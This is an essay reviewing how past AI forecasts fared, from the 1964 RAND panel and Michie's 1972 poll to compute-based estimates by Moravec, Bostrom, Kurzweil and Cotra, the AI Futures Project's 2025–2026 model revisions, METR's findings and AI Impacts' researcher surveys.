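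Quartiles measure how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is. But several panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave the event a 50% chance. If that ratio held for the IQ machine, the typical panellist was 90% confident it would exist by about 2011.

### How the panel's other dates turned out

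Gordon and Helmer listed the automation items in order of their median dates and gave exact years for some, so the others must fall in between.

| Item | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control of all air traffic, with continuous tracking | 1974 | Not achieved by then: radar did not cover the oceans, and as late as 2014 controllers lost track of a Malaysian airliner over the South China Sea |
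| Office automation displaces a quarter of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Employment in offices and services grew |
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–1979 | An American company sold it from 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Became routine for major languages after 2016 |
| Robots collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve in the home | 1979–1990 | Most homes still have nothing more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner |
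| **Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests** | **1990** | **Not before the 2020s** |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Readers moved to the web from the mid-1990s, mostly without printing anything |
| People extend their intelligence by linking brain and computer | 2010 | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer but do not make anyone cleverer |
| International agreements guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | No such agreements exist |

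The panel predicted well where engineers already had the main components. A legal search service needed only a large computer, a telephone line and someone to type in the cases. Translation required a great deal of knowledge about the world, although it had looked like a similar clerical job. The panel expected both in the later 1970s, which suggests that its members could not tell which tasks would be hard for a machine.

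Some of their forecasts were also too slow. They expected electronic newspapers to come after the IQ machine, but newspapers went online about a quarter of a century before any machine could have passed the test. The clearest error described in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short retrospective, is another slow forecast. The population panel expected about eight billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

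Bauman counts automatic translation among the many predictions that came true, although it arrived about forty years late. The prediction of an IQ machine now belongs in the same category. It would have looked like a failure in 2010, but the machine has since arrived, later than predicted.

One panellist pointed out that announcing a forecast may change the outcome, a problem that applies to any prominent AI forecast. If respected experts say that an intelligent machine is close, investors may pay for the work that brings it closer. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecaster can allow for this. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event once the experts have announced the probability *x*. Provided that *f* changes smoothly, there is at least one value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, and experts who announce that value will be correct. If announcing a higher probability makes the event less likely,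 there is exactly one such value. If it makes the event more likely, there may be several, so a low forecast and a high one could each match the probability that results from announcing it.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Eight years after the RAND study, a group closer to the subject gave much later dates. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, and almost nobody chose a shorter time.

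The 20-year date fell in 1992, when computers could recognise carefully spoken words and play strong chess but could not hold a conversation. The 50-year date, which was the median answer, fell in 2022. On 30 November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss almost any subject in fluent English. It also invented facts, made elementary mistakes in reasoning and could not carry out a long piece of work, so it did not have the intelligence of an adult. Respondents who chose 50 years were also wrong, though by far less than those who chose 20. Those who chose "more than 50" have not been wrong so far, but they gave no date to check.

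Michie's article helps to explain the caution, because it shows that people in the field already knew a machine could beat experts at one task and remain far below human level overall. By 1973 a program called DENDRAL could identify certain classes of organic compound better than chemists with doctorates. Yet Michie thought it would be much harder to build a machine that could walk to the tobacconist and back than to write the software that had guided Apollo to the Moon. A few equations completely described the simple world the Apollo computer dealt with, while on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. He also thought that drawing general lessons from experience was the most important ability and the one researchers understood least.

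Most of the respondents who answered expected success to enrich human intellectual and cultural life. About half saw a "negligible" risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, while most of the others saw a "substantial" risk and a few an "overwhelming" one.

Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record samples of opinion. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that respondents also seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years most likely may have rounded up to 50.

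### What well-known individuals said

The best-known public statements were bolder. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Muehlhauser concludes from histories of the field that some of the earliest AI researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

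Muehlhauser suggests that chess was partly responsible for this optimism. Some researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, but the researchers were more seriously wrong about what success at chess would mean. By the time Deep Blue won, it was clear that its method of searching enormous numbers of positions had little to do with most of what people use their minds for.

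The most frequently quoted dates come from five people:

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Date predicted | State at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1985 | Programs of hand-written rules gave advice in narrow fields |
| Irving John Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | Computers beat everyone at chess but could not understand a simple story reliably |
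| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved "within a generation" | 1990s | Researchers had no agreed route to general intelligence |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Programs could discuss toy blocks and little else |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | People have the technology to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Chatbots passed professional examinations but were unreliable and could not work alone for long |
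| Shane Legg | 2011 | There is a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Not yet due |

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the second of his two dates to *Life* magazine and later said the journalist had misquoted him. The 1967 statement is better evidence of his view because it comes from his own book, but "substantially solved" is vague enough that a defender could dispute whether the prediction failed.

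Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made his forecast in the essay that popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when superhuman intelligence ends human control of the future. He predicted that the means to create such an intelligence would exist within 30 years and that it would be created soon afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The 30-year forecast has failed, but the wider range has four years left.

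Of the five, only Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a full timeline. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Nothing that has happened so far is strong evidence against those figures, and unlike Simon, who gave a single date, Legg showed how uncertain he was.

### The database of 95 predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample of predictions because people remember the ones that failed most badly. Armstrong and Sotala instead analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a database assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

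Armstrong and Sotala had to turn each statement into one year. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% probability, and the median answer if the source was a survey of experts. They left the dates unchanged for predictions about machines a little below or well above human level, reasoning that there were few of either kind and about as many of one as the other. For phrases such as "during this century", they had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline.

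Whatever the year, forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Critics of AI forecasting often cite this result because a date that stays 20 years away seems to come from habit rather than evidence.

A forecaster could honestly have predicted AI within 20 years in 1966, in 1986 and in 2006. Suppose they think AI depends on a discovery that has the same chance of happening every year, about 3.4%. The chance of making it within the next 20 years is then 50%, however many years have already passed without it. But under this theory, there was only a one in eight chance of going 60 years without the discovery, as has now happened. That is a reason to doubt the theory, but not enough to refute it.

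Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. If this were true, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before each forecaster's expected death. They found no such cluster. Only 12 of the predictions they could test, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's other widely cited result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, is invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to mistakes in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. One clue was that the public version of the database did not separate experts from non-experts. The study therefore cannot settle whether experts predict better.

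*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) again judged experts to be unreliable on AI dates, partly on the basis of five case studies. One was the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. The organisers thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. They included some of the best-qualified people in the world, so ignorance of what was then known is unlikely to explain why the prediction failed. The paper recommends giving models more weight than expert judgement and stating much greater uncertainty whichever is used.

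### Whose predictions were in the sample?

Muehlhauser's main complaint is that the collected forecasts come from very few circles. He estimates that about 70% come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Simon and Minsky belong to the first group, and Legg's date comes from one of Kruel's interviews.

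People in the same circle borrow each other's arguments, so 95 predictions contain much less information than 95 independent opinions would. The cluster at 15 to 25 years might reflect how AI researchers in general think, or only how three groups of enthusiasts do.

The treatment of Michie's poll makes the problem worse. Under the rule for surveys, the poll counted as a single prediction. According to Grace, 63 people answered the question about adult human intelligence, while the database has only 11 other predictions from before 1980. (A twelfth appears to be an accidental duplicate of the poll, taken from another paper.) If each respondent had counted separately, they would have outnumbered all the other early predictions combined by nearly six to one, and the typical early forecast would have been 50 years instead of 20.

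Those 63 computer scientists expected a longer wait than respondents in almost all the surveys held between then and 2015, which typically gave medians of 30 to 40 years. Grace concludes that the very first AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic, but the field apparently took less than two decades to become about as cautious as it was in 2015. Grace also notes that the database consists mainly of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers because people who expect AI in the distant future have less reason to write articles about it.

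This argument shows that most experts in 1972 did not share Simon's optimism, but not that they knew much about the date. People who had no idea and picked an option near the end of the scale might also have split into roughly equal thirds for 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

The published predictions differ by about a century, which means many of them must be wrong, but AI Impacts points out that their overall spread could still be informative. Apart from the very oldest, early and late predictions look much alike. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning from events, since learning should have changed their estimates.

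### Which verdicts have changed?

When Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012, the predicted dates that had already passed were mostly those of early optimists. Comparing failed forecasts with open ones therefore largely meant comparing old forecasts with new ones. They found the two groups indistinguishable, which suggested that the newer forecasts would fail as well. Many of the newer forecasts are only now being tested. Forecasters who said between 2000 and 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away were predicting dates between 2015 and 2037.

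In January 2015, Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the forecasts in Michie's poll had not yet proved wrong. Since the end of 2022, only the forecasts of "more than 50 years" remain in that group. The median answer is only four years late so far, while Simon's date is 41 years late and Good's is 26.

Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as accurate if its error was within 30% of its horizon, and the same standard can be used to compare these predictions. The median answer in Michie's poll had a horizon of 50 years, which allows an error of 15 years, so it would count as accurate if human-level AI arrived by 2037. Vinge's 30-year forecast would count as accurate if superhuman intelligence became possible by 2032, and Legg's median if human-level AI arrived by 2033. The extended deadlines have already passed for Simon's prediction (1991), the RAND panel's prediction of an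 IQ machine (1997) and Good's prediction (2010). The standard is more lenient for distant dates because the allowed error grows with the horizon, but the early optimists' predictions would fail under any reasonable alternative.

If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, several of the later forecasters will look prescient. Their reasons will matter as much as their dates, because if people predict it in "20 years" every decade, the last of them will eventually be right, and their forecast will look as accurate as one from someone who worked the date out.

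## Can the date be calculated from computing power and trends?

Some forecasters did work the date out. Since the 1980s the usual method has been to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, project when that much becomes affordable, and read off the date. If *A* is the computation people can afford today, *C* is the amount required, and affordable computation grows by *r* powers of ten a year, the wait in years is

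(log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *A*) / *r*

Forecasts of the price and power of computers have been more accurate than most, so *A* and *r* seem like a sound basis for a date. *C* is harder to estimate because nobody has built human-level AI and measured how much computing it needs. Forecasters have usually based their estimates of *C* on the human brain.

### Matching the brain

Moravec used the method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and noted that the computing a dollar could buy had grown a thousandfold every 20 years since about 1900. On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer would by 2030.

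Ten years later, Moravec made a new estimate in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina does this for a million points ten times a second, so matching it would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

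In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used 10^14 operations a second as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. He based his upper estimate on the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. He assumed about 10^11 cells with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 five-bit signals a second through each synapse, which gives roughly 10^17 operations a second.

Kurzweil settled on 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that around 2020, and allowed several more years for the software. He extended the same trend to arrive at 2045 for the singularity. He calculated that by then $1,000 would buy as much computation as all human brains perform together, and a year's worldwide spending on computers would buy a billion times as much.

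| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Growth in computing | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A thousandfold every 20 years | 2010 (supercomputer) | 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998–1999 | 10^14 | Doubling about every year | 2020s (cheap computer) | 2040 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Doubling every 12 to 18 months | 2004–2008 (low figure), 2015–2024 (high figure) | Superintelligence by about 2033 |
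| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Doubling about every year, and speeding up | About 2020 ($1,000 computer) | 2029, with the singularity in 2045 |

Most of the hardware arrived on schedule. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, both within Bostrom's ranges. In 2010 the fastest machine performed more than 10^15, over a hundred times what Moravec had estimated in 1988 would be needed. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since $1,000 in 2020 bought a graphics card capable of roughly 10^13 to 10^14. But when these machines were new, none of them ran AI that was close to human level.

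One reason is that all these figures are for running a mind, and producing one takes far more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model well below human level, took about 10^23 operations to train. A computer that performs 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's estimate of what would match the brain, would have needed more than 30 years to train GPT-3.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, nevertheless calls the method's track record surprisingly good, especially compared with what other people were probably predicting at the time. That assessment is fair to Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Moravec's of 2040, neither of which is due yet, but it is hard to extend to Moravec's earlier date of 2010.

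### What a mistake costs

If the estimate of *C* is wrong by *k* powers of ten, the date is wrong by

*k* / *r* years

Suppose the true requirement is a thousand times the estimate, so *k* is 3. If computing power doubles every two years, *r* is about 0.15 and the forecast is 20 years too early. If it grows tenfold every two years, *r* is 0.5 and the forecast is six years too early.

An error in *r* shifts distant forecasts more. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, so it adds two years to a two-year forecast and 30 years to a 30-year one. The growth rate can also change. Companies have recently increased their computing power mainly by spending more, and they cannot keep multiplying their budgets for decades. When spending levels off, *r* falls towards the rate at which chips get cheaper, and each remaining tenfold increase in computing power then takes several years longer.

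### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the cost of training to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the steps in *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, how much it would take to train a neural network of that size with 2020 methods, and how far better algorithms would reduce that total. Cotra then used projections of chip prices and companies' budgets to convert the result into a date.

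The computation needed for training depends heavily on how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback comes after a year of activity instead of a second, training takes about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra did not know how long feedback would take, so she calculated the computation needed for short, medium and long delays.

Other anchors didn't rely on this assumption. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10^24 operations if the brain performs 10^15 a second for 30 years. Developers passed that figure by 2023 without producing human-level AI. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them, and the median was about 2050.

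Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in 2021 that nobody can know the requirement in this way. He argued that a brain and a computer use their operations so differently that we can infer little about one from a total for the other. Researchers might also discover a method that changes the requirement by an unpredictable amount. He declined to give a date, and a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten quotes him calling the naming of years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Still, he thought Cotra's date was too late, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people working hard on the problem would probably find better ones first.

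One reader in that thread accepted Yudkowsky's premise but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if human-level AI depends on an undiscovered idea, plentiful computing power won't produce it, so Cotra's estimate of 2050 is the earliest plausible date.

The formula partly answers Yudkowsky. If computation grows by half a power of ten a year, a requirement that is uncertain by six powers of ten in either direction makes the date uncertain by 12 years in either direction. That range is wide but still excludes many dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans hours or days ahead, barely changes the result. Neither point helps if the missing ingredient is unrelated to computation. So far, though,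 developers have got most of their gains by using more computation. The nearest thing to a change of method came around 2024, when they began letting models reason at length before answering, and Alexander judges that too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The parameter that went wrong

Alexander now thinks Cotra's date is about 20 years too late. The error was in the growth rate, not the strange anchors. Forecasters measure progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 extension of the model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten cites a comparison by John Crox, based on Epoch AI data, in which the actual figure was 10.7-fold.

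The model required closing a gap of roughly 12 powers of ten. Starting from 2020, that takes 22 years at the first rate (until 2042) and 12 years at the second (until 2032). Cotra's median was later than both dates because Cotra assumed that budgets would eventually stop growing so fast. By contrast, an error of one power of ten in the requirement would have moved the date by less than two years.

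Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which actually improved by about 200%. The lower figure was based mainly on a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra reduced that figure, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later work found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where researchers have more left to discover. Using the paper's figure without the reduction would have brought the date forward by less than four years, so most of this error came from the evidence rather than Cotra's adjustment.

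Two critics had come close to identifying the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers. He gave algorithmic progress as an example, but he mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep improving. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also warned that the model gave too narrow a forecast because it used single fixed values for quantities that were uncertain and would change. Cotra had acknowledged that algorithms were the part of the model that had received the least attention. Yet the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

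When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version, the date came out at 2030. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't prove that one bad number caused the whole error. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have fixed the answer in advance, so that with a better figure for algorithms, the author would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Nobody can test this, but the same suspicion applies to any model with many parameters that its builder has to guess.

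### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

Forecasters can now measure how quickly AI systems are improving at useful work, so they no longer have to start from the brain. Kinniment and colleagues put METR's time horizon at up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after 6.2 more doublings, which would take 22 months, until September 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally reported for 2019 to 2024, it would take until mid-2030.

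This calculation has the same form as Moravec's and also needs a requirement. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", a system the company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, lowered his estimate from three years to one (at an 80% success rate) because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) doubts that horizons longer than about a month mean very much, or that anyone will have good tests for them.

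The forecast date also depends on the shape of the curve. A system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 36 months. Two forecasters could agree on every measurement so far while one assumes steady doubling and the other assumes this slight speed-up.

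Naam disputes the growth rate as well as the level. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If the forecast depends on AI automating ordinary work, that slower rate is the relevant one, though four months is a short period for estimating it.

A second method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this their favourite in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define uplift as the factor by which AI increases programmers' speed, so it equals 1 when AI makes no difference, and they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes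 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The calculation's weak point is its starting value for AI uplift. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, though employees probably overestimate the uplift. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date from May 2028 to May 2029.

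The third method uses revenue, which companies can measure exactly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. But the growth rate has varied. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The same calculation gives 2033 at the 2024 rate and early 2030 at the 2026 rate. Every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI. The forecasters treat this method as weak evidence.

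### One model, four versions

The AI Futures Model combines such trends in a simulation with three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it develops "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, automated researchers improve AI further. Some simulated runs then reach superintelligence within months, while others stall for lack of computing power. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different parameter values, some taken from data and the rest what they describe as intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the output for whatever they think the model leaves out.

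The December 2025 model replaced one that the same group had built for AI 2027, their detailed scenario of the near future. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. This change came more from a correction to the modelling than from new data. The forecasters had decided that, before coding was fully automated, AI would speed up research less than they had previously thought.

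From then on the dates moved earlier:

| Version | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons, along with the sudden popularity of coding agents. In August the forecasters added the uplift and revenue methods. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking, but he had guessed the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

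The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled. METR staff had spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, and they guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Lifland and colleagues also calculated 1.7 and compared it with the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

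This revision produced the forecasters' 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters also now see a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. They based the revision on their estimate of how much AI helps researchers before it can replace them, the same estimate they had lowered the previous December.

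### How strong was the new evidence?

A probability of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against. For someone who fully believed that figure, the METR study's findings would need to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one to raise the probability of a speed-up to 50%.

The study is informative, but hard to regard as that strong. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rival models. Outsiders cannot judge between these explanations because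 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The forecasters' change of mind makes more sense if they never fully believed the 4%, which reflected uncertainty about the model's parameters but not the chance that the model itself was wrong. The same problem affects one of their new calculations, which kept only the simulated runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7. Those runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but they were extreme cases within the model, so this date depends on the part of the model with the least support. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

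Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separately checks whether a doubling is plausible. Progress depends on better algorithms and more training computation. If the supply of computation grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's employees estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to what the calculation requires.

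The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. He also doubts the employees' answers, which came from informal polls. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep current models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

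His argument weakens the claim that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, but not the claim that the acceleration happened. Extra computation would also shorten timelines for as long as Anthropic could keep adding it. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report provides no evidence on whether that automation would lead to superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates greatly.

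### From months to decades

Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but the size of these revisions suggests how far off a forecast can be. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was about four years away. By the following August, he had moved it to less than two years from that same December, which cut the original wait in half. A proportional error in a 30-year forecast would be 15 years. These forecasters also had advantages that Moravec and Bostrom lacked, including working systems to measure and new data every few months.

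Over decades, the factors that a model leaves out have mattered more than the ones it includes. The calculations of the 1980s and 1990s covered hardware but had no measured term for algorithms or training. Cotra added both but underestimated progress in algorithms. Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development, which forecasters now argue about most. Someone projecting to 2060 today cannot know which factor is still missing.

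Even so, the long projections were right that computing power would be one of the main things AI progress depended on, and Cotra foresaw the enormous growth in spending on data centres. Such forecasts can identify which quantities to watch long before they can predict the year. Forecasters still rely mostly on judgement to decide how wide the range of years should be. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same model and the same data, both gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by mid-2027 or earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

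## How well have expert surveys and forecasting panels done on AI?

Most of the shorter-range forecasts about AI's abilities that have resolved, from both surveys and panels, predicted slower progress than occurred. Most of the long-range forecasts are still open. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and since 2022 other organisations have asked superforecasters, specialists and the public for numerical forecasts. Surveys and panels collect the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, which averages out individual quirks but not mistakes that everyone shares.

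### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to judge what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. High-level machine intelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, because it seems to include physical work and requires machines to be better than people, not just equal. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, since narrowly beating people at each task would be enough.

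| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 50% chance that machines beat people at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 respondents expected to wait 45 years for machines that beat people at every task, only slightly less than the 50-year median in Michie's 1972 poll. The date hardly moved in the next six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers evidently did not base their date for "every task" on their forecasts for individual tasks.

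AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents. It reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that this did not distort the results much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond, so the survey did not depend on those with strong opinions. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected the milestone 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. A bigger problem is that respondents are selected for publishing AI research, which doesn't require skill at forecasting. AI Impacts sees little reason to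 think the forecasts are highly reliable.

In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of machines surpassing people, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Half of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it probably right. Many researchers therefore expected machines to surpass people but did not expect an intelligence explosion to follow.

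### Tasks, occupations and averages

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The second group's date was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues find this surprising because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or be close to it.

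They suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced unusually fast.

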